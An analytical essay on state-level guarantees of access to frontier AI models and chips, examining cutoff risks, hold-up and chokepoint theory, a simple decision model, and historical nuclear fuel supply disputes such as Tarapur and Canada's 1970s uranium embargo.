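# Guaranteed AI access and the fear of being cut off

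## What an access guarantee promises and how access can be withdrawn

An access guarantee is a promise that a state will be able to keep using AI models or computing power it does not control. The state that relies on the supply is the recipient state, and the state whose laws bind the companies providing the models or chips is the supplier state. In most proposals, the recipient gives up or accepts limits on frontier AI development, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose models. In return, it may keep using frontier models that others build.

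Few states could act as suppliers. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Most other governments have to choose between depending on foreign AI and using weaker AI of their own. Those that depend on foreign AI risk a cutoff, in which a company or government withdraws the supply, whether or not it was targeting the recipient. A recipient's fallback is whatever it can still use after a cutoff.

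### The bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its allies, modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. The shared benefits, which might be subsidized access to models or computing capacity reserved for running them, would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier hardware and software.

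Other proposals differ in what each side gives. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It is much stricter about development, since it aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence. Yet the preamble in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, and the commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* presents the right to buy monitored chips as a reason to join. Under a proposal from the research group Forethought, countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying the United States with chips, and the United States would keep supplying them with frontier AI in return. Forethought does not advise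 these countries to develop frontier AI themselves.

Washington could also make the offer directly. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a June 2026 workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, considers "assured access" to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, the deal would be most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what a country without such assets could offer.

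*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the reasons a leading state might share AI's benefits into three classes. The first is economic and social, since the gains from AI may otherwise go mainly to rich countries and owners of capital. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs. The third is geopolitical and covers a leading state's interest in common safety standards, a less reckless AI race, collective security and partners against its rivals.

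Guarantees that exchange access for restraint belong mostly to the geopolitical class. Dennis and colleagues describe this exchange as making it less damaging to lose a race. If the leaders' commitments to share are credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky contest. But the exchange is hard to reconcile with self-determination, because the recipient gives up part of the capacity that self-determination requires. If the leaders then break their commitments, a recipient that had relied on the promised benefits can end up more dependent than before.

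Dennis and colleagues also raise objections to benefit sharing itself. It may be redundant, since markets already spread AI widely and anyone with the hardware can download capable models for free. That objection is fair while the market stays open, but a guarantee is meant for when a supplier closes it. Sharing may also backfire. In some models of competition, it narrows the gap between leader and follower, which leads the follower to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. This worry probably applies more to sharing chips and technical know-how than to metered use of a finished model.

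### Four forms of access

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. API (application programming interface) access is use of a model over the internet while the weights stay with the provider. The customer's software sends a request to the provider's data centre and receives an answer. Because the customer never holds the weights, the provider can immediately close an account or block a whole country. It can also take smaller steps that are harder to prove, such as slowing the service or giving foreign customers an older model. Blocking by country is routine. Dennis and colleagues recorded that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and Syria.

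Rented computing power gives the recipient time on chips in someone else's data centre, where it can run a model it chooses. Dennis and colleagues say an advantage of cloud computing is that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. This is a drawback for a recipient worried about being cut off, because the provider can end the service as quickly as it could end API access. The recipient is still somewhat better off than with API access, because if it has kept copies of its data and the weights it was running, it can move them to another data centre with room for them.

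Chips on the recipient's own soil are harder to cut off. An ordinary chip keeps working whatever its maker decides, so the supplier can only refuse spare parts, software fixes and the next generation of hardware. Such a refusal does its damage over months and years, as machines fail and other countries move to faster ones. Controls built into the chips would let the supplier restrict their use after delivery. All the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology somewhere in their production, and the 2024 op-ed *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that Washington could therefore make such controls a condition of export. A state with its own data centre also needs models to run there, and if it has no weights of its own, it has to rely on those that developers have published openly.

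A supplier has the least power to withdraw access when the recipient holds a copy of the model's weights. Once the recipient has the file and the chips to run it, the supplier can only withhold later versions, but the recipient may still come to depend on those. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that continuous updates and connections to outside services can gradually tie even a home-grown model to foreign suppliers. A recipient that refuses the updates stays independent, but its model becomes outdated. A state that holds the weights but rents the chips is as exposed to being cut off as any other cloud customer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that small and middle powers can realistically control inference, the running of trained models, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace.

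Suppliers rank the four forms in roughly the opposite order. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could accept chips and weights, break the agreement and keep both. He therefore wants benefit-sharing that empowers recipients but still holds up if they defect. It may not be possible to do both, because the supplier enforces the recipient's promise of restraint through its power to revoke access, and that power is also the recipient's best reason to doubt the supplier's promise of access.

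### Who can stop supply, and why

The provider itself can end access by leaving a market, retiring a model or running out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading American developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They think a failing developer would more likely find a buyer than close, but a sale would change its costs and pace of development, and its customers would have no say.

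The supplier's government can stop the provider from supplying access, usually through an export control, which forbids sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or to foreigners, without a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski trace how American controls expanded from chips to AI models. From October 2022, the United States tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential treatment for eighteen close allies. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The underlying statute remained, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against two Anthropic models already in service. Anthropic disabled them for everyone because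 it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. China has its own export controls and could restrict future models from its companies.

A third government may also be able to interrupt the supply through sanctions or export controls. Sanctions ban dealings with a particular country, organisation or person, usually as punishment or to force a change of conduct. Export controls broadly restrict products rather than customers, though governments often combine the two. Both can apply to companies abroad. Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chipmaker anywhere in the world that uses American technology must obey American limits on whom it serves. A recipient could hold a sincere promise from a European cloud company, backed by that company's own government, and still lose the service because the company complies with American rules.

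The reasons for a cutoff vary as much as the parties. In O'Keefe's agreement, a cutoff can be a punishment, since expulsion ends supply. Dennis and colleagues worry about bargaining, where a state comes to run its public services on foreign models and the supplier then threatens to revoke them unless the state adopts certain policies. A supplier that has no quarrel with the recipient may still suspend a model after finding that it can do something dangerous. Shortages can also lead to cutoffs. Chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which concludes that the United States has more reason to put every chip to its highest-value use. Supplying foreign customers may not be a high priority. Some cutoffs are accidental, caused by a technical failure or by an order with another target.

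A promise that rules out one of these reasons doesn't protect against the others. A government could sincerely pledge never to use AI access as a weapon and still suspend a model for safety reasons, or send scarce chips to its own companies first. A guarantee could list the permitted reasons for suspension, but someone would have to check that the stated reason was the real one.

### Why enriched uranium is the usual comparison

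Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains between 3 and 5 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapons material. Supplier states therefore have a reason to offer fuel to countries that refrain from enriching uranium themselves, but those countries have to ask whether the supply will continue. Similarly, in the AI bargain, countries refrain from training frontier models in return for the use of finished ones, and have to ask whether their access will last.

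*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several of the proposals treat advanced chips like fissile material, as a scarce physical input that governments can count and withhold. Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration makes control easier for suppliers and leaves a recipient with fewer alternative suppliers after a cutoff.

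The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the diplomatic precedent. It restrains the spread of weapons while promising all its parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues add that it also created a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that resentment of that inequality has grown.

O'Keefe concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because AI has far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. Some other differences matter more for access guarantees. A reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel already in its core, whereas an API can fail in the middle of a task. LEU cannot power a bomb without further enrichment, but a frontier model may be dangerous as customers use it, so AI suppliers have safety reasons to interrupt service that fuel suppliers do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency can also store LEU for years and it remains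 useful, while a stored model becomes outdated as new ones appear.

### Judging a guarantee

How far a recipient can rely on such an arrangement, nuclear or digital, depends on who can stop supply, how quickly a cutoff would cause harm, what the recipient can fall back on, and who decides whether the recipient has met the conditions for supply.

More parties can often cut off access than have signed the guarantee. A contract with a company does not bind the company's government, which could still block supply. Even if that government also signs a treaty guaranteeing access, the company could go bankrupt.

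How quickly losing access matters depends on the form of access and what the recipient uses it for. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, where a gap of days could matter. They describe this as a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

The usual fallback is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with closed American models, whose safeguards were switched off, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Because the test measured skill at attack, it is a poor guide to translation or tax administration, where an open model may do well.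 Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier models and which can run on "good enough" AI.

The party that decides whether to cut off access is often, but not always, the party able to do it. In satellite navigation, the United States was both. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, on its own judgement. Russia restored its own system, GLONASS, while Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou. The three programmes cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Woodward and Rogoyski read this as proof that the possibility of denial is enough to make even allies build their own system. Europe also wanted a satellite industry, so the fear of being cut off cannot explain all of the spending. Still, European governments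 built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

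## Why a promise of access is hard to believe

European governments could doubt that their access to GPS would last without accusing the United States of bad faith. A government may mean its promise and still find, ten years later, that it would gain by breaking it, so sincerity alone is not enough. Theorists call a promise a credible commitment when others believe it because the promiser will still want to keep it, or be unable to break it, when the time comes.

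*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the difficulty of making promises of access believable as a central challenge for any agreement to share AI's benefits. It gives the example of China promising to let Western states build their own radically transformative AI even if China developed it first. Nobody could put much confidence in that promise without very robust technical and institutional measures.

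### Hold-up

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment or sacrifice that would be expensive to undo. The standard account is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. In their example, a printer installs a press to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. This just covers the printer's daily costs of $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500 and the printer will accept, because the money for the press is already spent. A printer who foresees this won't install the press without some protection, such as a long contract or a merger with the publisher.

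The recipient state in an access guarantee is in the printer's position. It has given up its own AI programme, losing the researchers who moved abroad and the experience its engineers would have gained from training large models. Such a programme is easy to stop but may take years to restart.

Oliver Williamson examined one remedy in *Credible Commitments* (1983). The party that might cheat hands over a hostage, something it will lose if it breaks the deal. The hostage should be something the holder doesn't much want, because a holder who wants to keep it has a reason to invent a breach. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the ugly one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. By this test, AI chips stored abroad would be an awkward hostage, since almost any host would want them.

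States also use each other's dependence to demand better terms. Under a treaty that took effect in 1876, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free, and Hawaii's planters expanded enormously to serve that one market. The United States sought more when the treaty came up for renewal, and the version ratified in 1887 gave it exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station. Three years later, Congress wiped out Hawaii's advantage with a general tariff law that was not aimed at Hawaii. The law abolished the duty on other countries' raw sugar and granted American growers a bounty.

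*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) describes how a state passes up an otherwise productive investment when it foresees that the investment would give another state more power to extract political concessions. Investments that were never made are hard to observe, so Carnegie looks for the effect indirectly, through the World Trade Organization (WTO). If WTO rules stop members from using trade to extort concessions, membership should help most where extortion was most likely, between states that differ in power, type of government or alliances.

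She derives this prediction from a formal model and tests it on trade between pairs of states. WTO membership raises trade most between politically dissimilar states. It also raises investment in fixed capital and trade in contract-intensive goods, which depend heavily on investments tailored to a particular buyer or seller. These findings are what one would expect if the WTO works by reducing the fear of hold-up. But states choose whether to join, so other differences between members and non-members could explain part of the effect.

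The result is encouraging for access guarantees, but I would not carry it over whole.

WTO rules let governments restrict trade on national-security grounds, and governments usually justify AI controls on those grounds. A WTO member can also answer a breach with its own tariffs, but a recipient that has given up frontier development has no frontier AI to withhold in return. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, a chapter of her later book, Carnegie (2015) argues that institutions that solve hold-up problems displace coercion into other policy areas. A supplier that could no longer threaten to cut off AI access might threaten to cut off aid or arms sales instead.

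### Chokepoints

Hold-up theory usually concerns two parties, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from networks. Large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Weaponized interdependence is the use of such a central position to spy on others (the panopticon effect) or deny them service (the chokepoint effect).

A government needs legal authority over a network's hubs, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, to collect information from the hubs (the panopticon) or to use them to cut off other states (the chokepoint). Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show that these conditions matter separately from a country's size or military strength. Financial messaging runs through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. The United States and its allies could compel SWIFT both to hand over information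 and to cut off other states, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from the companies at the hubs without its allies' consent. But it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut off other states, so it had only the panopticon. Two case studies can show that the theory is plausible, but not how often states use these powers.

Frontier AI appears to meet the conditions for both effects. The US government has jurisdiction over the leading American developers, and export-control law gives it a way to make them stop serving foreigners. API access also makes spying easier, because every request passes through the provider's servers and may reveal what a foreign ministry is working on. A recipient that runs its own copy of a model on its own chips avoids most of these risks.

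American allies have limited protection. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some with no American presence. European governments protested, and France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

A state with this much power might still gain by limiting it. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). A dominant country threatens to withdraw goods or services that other countries rely on, and can extract concessions up to the value of what they would lose. The other countries anticipate this and switch to substitutes in advance, even inferior ones. The dominant country then loses both trade and leverage, so it can do better by committing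 beforehand to limit its demands.

Without such a commitment, other countries do too much to protect themselves against being cut off. Many networks are more useful the more countries use them, so a country that moves to a substitute gains security but ignores the loss to those that stay. If every country does this, the result is more fragmentation than they would have chosen together. Clayton and colleagues also find that the dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an entire input, so a little diversification can greatly reduce that power. If that holds for AI, a mediocre second supplier may be worth more to a recipient than one would expect from its models' test scores.

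### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let A be the value of access to a state, O the value of its own AI programme, F the value of its fallback after forgoing that programme, and p the probability of a cutoff. The state accepts the guarantee if

(1 − p)A + pF > O

If A is greater than F, this is the same as p < (A − O) / (A − F). In the table, access is worth 10 for each of the three states.

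| Own programme (O) | Fallback (F) | Highest cutoff risk it tolerates | Value kept if the supplier takes half the gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.86 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 5.5 |

A state with a weak programme can tolerate a two-in-three chance of being cut off, because it gives up little by accepting the promise. Improving its fallback from 1 to 3 raises the tolerable risk to 86%. A state with a strong programme should refuse if the risk is above 22%. This is a problem for the supplier, because the states that can most easily accept are the ones whose restraint is worth least.

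The last column describes hold-up without a cutoff. Once the recipient has dropped its programme, access is worth A − F more to it than its fallback. If the supplier then threatens to withdraw access and the two settle by splitting that difference evenly, the state with the strong programme keeps 5.5, less than the 8 it gave up. It should refuse the guarantee even if it is certain the supplier will never carry out the threat. Secure access would have been worth 10, so both sides lose a deal that could have benefited them.

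A one-shot calculation ignores time. If the chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent each year, it reaches about 40 per cent over ten years, but the recipient will have had some years of use before losing access. Meanwhile, its fallback may deteriorate as its engineers leave. The calculation also treats p, the chance of a cutoff, as fixed, but a supplier has more to gain from threatening a recipient whose fallback is poor. Improving the fallback may therefore make a threat less likely as well as less harmful.

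The recipient's own programme is also open to interference, because it probably runs on imported chips. O therefore carries some cutoff risk too, and a state that assumes its own programme is secure will be too reluctant to accept a guarantee. But cutoffs are more likely in a crisis, when access may be worth much more than its average value, so a state that couldn't withstand a bad outcome may reasonably refuse a guarantee that looks good on average.

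### Sharing technology instead of paying

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, explains why paying a lagging state to stay out of the AI race may fail, and why sharing technology with it may work better. It models two states that choose in each round whether to do AI research. Research costs money, produces a discovery with some probability, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is useful in itself and may also be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting harm.

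If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap between them widens with every discovery the leader makes. The laggard's threat to resume racing becomes less worrying, so the leader will pay less to prevent it and at some point would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again shortly before. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still. This reasoning can continue back to the beginning, in which case they never make the deal. A single payment up front doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

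Under the sharing agreement, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays constant, so if the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing from the same distance behind. The laggard also has a reason to comply, because its stock of knowledge grows without it paying for the research. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can hold even when one side can't observe whether the other is complying, but that in some cases only payment works. Payment agreements are most likely to collapse when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off.

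Whether the leader and the laggard cooperate depends on the size of the gap between them. In one computed example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, while a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share. Both cooperate only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they make losing the race only a quarter as harmful, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has too little to fear. But if accidents would be very harmful, the leader may share with a laggard that is hopelessly far behind, just to keep it from experimenting.

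Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The original American-Soviet draft concentrated on stopping the spread of weapons. The countries that objected to it included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the final text promised the objectors help with civilian nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain in which states renounced weapons in return for this help. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the disagreement but argue that the promise was essential to winning over the states that had to renounce weapons.

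Most access guarantees look more like payment than technology sharing. Stafford and Trager don't model API access, and mention it only in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. But by their logic, API access should have the same weakness as money. The recipient gets to use better models without getting better at building them, so its threat to resume racing weakens. Teaching its engineers to train frontier models would preserve the threat, but suppliers that want to limit the number of frontier developers have good reason not to.

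### Promises from a government that may change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the more extreme problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. The recipient of an access guarantee must also judge how its supplier will behave after becoming much stronger, though the paper doesn't discuss such guarantees.

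One way to make a promise believable is to tie one's hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss only if one breaks the promise. Public pledges do this by putting a government's reputation at stake. In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands restrains even an aggressive government if the loss is at least as large as its gain from breaking the promise. That condition is very hard to meet when the gain is world dominance. The gain from cutting off one customer is usually much smaller, so a financial penalty that would be useless in their setting might be enough for an access guarantee.

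A supplier can also sink costs by spending money that it won't recover whatever it does later, but this works poorly. An aggressive government has at least as much reason as a restrained one to want others' trust, so it will spend the money too, and money already spent has no bearing on whether it later breaks the promise. For example, subsidising a data centre in the recipient country shows that the supplier wants the deal, but does little to stop it from switching off the models later. Patell and Guest think reducible costs, which the promiser pays up front and recovers by keeping its word, are more likely to work. Their examples include chips held in escrow abroad.

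Any of these penalties may become too small to deter the supplier as it grows more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty of $10 billion might deter a government today but be trivial once AI has transformed its economy. The penalty could grow with the supplier's economy, but the two sides would have to agree on that at the start, while the recipient still has something to bargain with.

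Governments' aims can also change after the promise. Elections bring in new people, and those already in office may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem and derive a threshold for when it leads to war. Suppose a rival would lose c by starting a preventive war and V by being dominated later. Even if the other government is restrained today, the rival will hold back only if the chance of that government turning aggressive is no more than c/V. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will attack when that chance is above 10 per cent.

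For an access guarantee, the equivalent threshold is the highest p the recipient will tolerate, and p has to account for future governments as well as the present one. The Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights, for example, lasted only about four months. A treaty or statute is harder to reverse than a regulation, but a determined later government can still withdraw from the treaty or repeal the statute.

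Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which make a promise very difficult or impossible to break. In their setting these are speculative, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system and all its successors will refuse to help with an attack. A supplier can give a more ordinary guarantee of access by handing over a model's weights, because it can't take that model back afterwards, whoever wins the next election.

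### What restrains suppliers

Still, suppliers often have good reasons to keep their promises. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue that global networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to diminish as others fill the gaps, though Farrell and Newman dispute this view. Nye adds that states with entangled economies are less likely to attack each other's systems, because they would damage themselves too.

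Reputation is one restraint on a supplier. If it cuts off one recipient, every other recipient will raise its estimate of p, and the supplier may lose deals it wanted. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible. But this works only if other states notice the breach and blame the supplier. They may not notice if the supplier merely slows the service, and they may excuse a suspension that it attributes to safety. Voters at home may not mind a broken promise to foreigners, particularly if they benefit from it. Reputation also restrains a government less if it expects to be so far ahead that it no longer needs partners.

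Lost sales matter most to the company, which usually doesn't order a politically motivated cutoff. The prospect of losing them may still deter a government whose AI industry earns much of its revenue abroad, since customers who leave may not return. This deterrent is weak if the recipient is a small market, or if computing power is so scarce that the company can sell the same capacity to someone else at little or no loss.

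A supplier's concern for its reputation and sales does little to protect a recipient from a cutoff caused by accident or by an order aimed at another target, because the supplier may not have considered the recipient at all.

Mutual dependence, where it exists, is probably the strongest restraint on a supplier. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) models trade with the possibility of hold-up and traces power to asymmetry in what two countries import from each other. The supplier's need for the recipient therefore has to be comparable to the recipient's need for the supplier, and it has to last. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more leverage than most recipients because the United States relies on their part of the chip supply chain, but that leverage will shrink if American factories can replace them. The two sides' threats also take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan stopped shipping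 chips, American data centres would keep running on the ones they already had, whereas a Taiwanese ministry that relied on an American API could lose access within hours.

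## Nuclear fuel cutoffs: India, Iran and the customers of the 1970s

A nuclear power station that loses its fuel supplier usually has months, and sometimes years, to find another. Several governments needed that time in the 1970s and 1980s, when suppliers that had promised to provide or enrich uranium delayed deliveries, attached new conditions or refused outright.

Much of the trouble goes back to May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, and a chemical process called reprocessing can separate it to make new fuel or bombs. Canada and the United States decided that their terms of sale had been too loose, and they tightened them for other customers as well as for India.

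### Tarapur

The Tarapur Atomic Power Station, about 100 kilometres north of Bombay, began with two American reactors. An agreement of August 1963, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), covered their fuel until 1993. The United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India would use only that uranium there. India could hold enough to load the reactors fully, plus any extra that both governments thought necessary to keep them running continuously. The agreement thus restricted both obvious fallbacks, a second supplier and a large stockpile. India also accepted international inspection of the fuel and promised to keep it out of weapons and not to reprocess it without American consent.

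The plutonium in the 1974 device came from the Canadian-supplied reactor, not from Tarapur, but that reactor had probably used American heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India called the test a peaceful explosion and said it had broken no promise. The United States obtained India's assurance that it would use the Tarapur fuel only at Tarapur, and continued to supply it.

Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. It barred fuel exports to any state without nuclear weapons that had not opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. India still legally counted as a state without nuclear weapons. The 1963 agreement had required inspection only of what the United States supplied, and India refused to open the plants it had built itself. The Act gave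 existing customers some time by applying the new condition only to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export would occur after 10 March 1980.

India applied for about 20 tonnes of fuel in September 1978 and a similar amount in August 1979, both before the filing deadline. American officials were still considering the requests when the March 1980 date passed. In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, decided that the new condition applied and that it could not approve the requests. The State Department's lawyers disagreed in a memo, which the US Senate (1980) printed with its hearings that June. They argued that "would occur" referred to the planned date of shipment, and that the shipments were late only because the US government had taken so long to decide.

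Carter overruled the commission on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its duty not to reprocess the spent fuel. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Congress could still block the export if both chambers voted against it. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes, the House rejected the shipment by 298 to 98, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 to 46.

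India could bargain with the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified at the hearings, estimated it at more than 1,000 kilograms and called it "a kind of hostage". India maintained that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could do as it liked with the fuel it already had. Rowen thought "blackmail" was not too strong a word for this. The State Department drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to keep supplying fuel, because after a cutoff the United States might lose its veto over reprocessing and international inspection at Tarapur might end.

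By then the delays had affected the station. When India filed its first application, it was running the reactors below capacity to save fuel, and the previous shipment had come by air to keep the fuel-element plant working. By August 1979 the fresh fuel was almost gone. Demand for electricity in the surrounding region exceeded what Tarapur could have produced even at full power. In October 1982 a member of India's upper house said the station was working at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity, though he did not say how much of the shortfall was due to fuel.

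Only one of the two shipments arrived. P. V. Narasimha Rao, then India's foreign minister, argued in the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) that an American law of 1978 could not alter an agreement of 1963. The Americans answered that Congress would not agree. Rao had a strong contractual case, but American courts and agencies follow a later statute over an earlier international agreement.

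Some members of parliament wanted India to cancel the agreement. Rao preferred to keep it because parts of it suited India. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply the fuel on the same terms. France at first seemed willing, then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, which India refused. One member of parliament asked why anyone should trust France, which had failed for six to eight years to deliver fuel for another Indian reactor.

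France and India settled the matter in November, hours before President Mitterrand arrived in New Delhi, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals*. France hoped to sell India more Mirage fighters. An Indian editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *Indo-French Ties*, doubted that France would have dropped its conditions without other considerations. The timing fits that suspicion but does not prove it. French fuel reached India in May 1983, more than four and a half years after the first delayed application.

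Tarapur also needed spare parts from abroad, which American law restricted along with fuel. In July 1983, Secretary of State George Shultz promised safety-related components if India could not find them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). The search for fuel resumed ten years later. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would stop supplying fuel when the arrangement expired that October, and that some Indian officials saw this as pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China supplied the station next, and later Russia.

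### Allied customers

India had tested a device and refused full inspection. Countries that had done neither also had trouble with their supplies.

*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that after the Indian test the United States postponed deliveries of nuclear materials to all states, including those with no connection to India's programme. Normal deliveries soon resumed, but another American decision that summer had longer-lasting effects. The US Atomic Energy Commission, then the main seller of enrichment outside the communist countries, stopped signing new contracts because it had already committed the full capacity of its plants. Governments planning new reactors had expected to order enrichment from the United States when they needed it, and now had to look elsewhere.

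Canada imposed its embargo deliberately, to prevent another Indian test rather than to punish its allies. *Changing scene for uranium in Canada* summarises its policy of September 1974, which gave priority to domestic needs, limited export contracts to ten years and required strict safeguards agreements with buyers. Canada tightened the policy again in December 1976. In a statement circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it said that future contracts would go only to non-nuclear-weapon states that ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted inspection of their entire nuclear programme. It also wanted stricter terms from existing customers, and suspended shipments to the European Community and Japan until they agreed. This was a form of hold-up because the customers had already built their reactors, although Canada wanted safeguards rather than money.

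West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified the treaty by then. The difficulty in Europe was largely France, according to a February 1977 news report, *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*. Uranium that entered one Community country could move freely to any other, and France, which had nuclear weapons, was not bound by the treaty or the agency's inspections. Canada therefore insisted on an agreement with the whole Community. This reportedly caused difficulties for West Germany, a NATO member, which needed the Canadian uranium in time to send it to the Soviet Union for enrichment.

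The Community publicly appealed for deliveries to continue in the European Commission's *European Community appeals to Canada to maintain supplies of nuclear fuel* (1977). The solution depended partly on the United States, where much Canadian uranium was enriched before going to Japan or Europe. That uranium then carried both Canadian and American conditions, a problem known as double labelling. In November 1977, NZPA-Reuter reported that an interim agreement between Canada and the United States had cleared the way for shipments to resume, though some problems with the double controls remained. Canada and the Community exchanged letters on the new terms in January 1978, about a year after the embargo began.

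Within three months the Community faced another threat. NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported that the American Act of March 1978 gave the Community's nine members about a month to agree to talks on revised safeguards or risk an embargo on American uranium. Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, was reasonably sure that they could avoid an embargo, but not that they would meet the deadline.

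### Eurodif, Bushehr and the Tehran reactor

Iran had tried to secure its fuel by buying into the plant that would make it. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was a joint venture that enriched uranium in France for its partners, which then included Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. Only France operated the plant and had access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that this limited the spread of sensitive know-how, while co-ownership was supposed to give the partners a strong assurance of supply.

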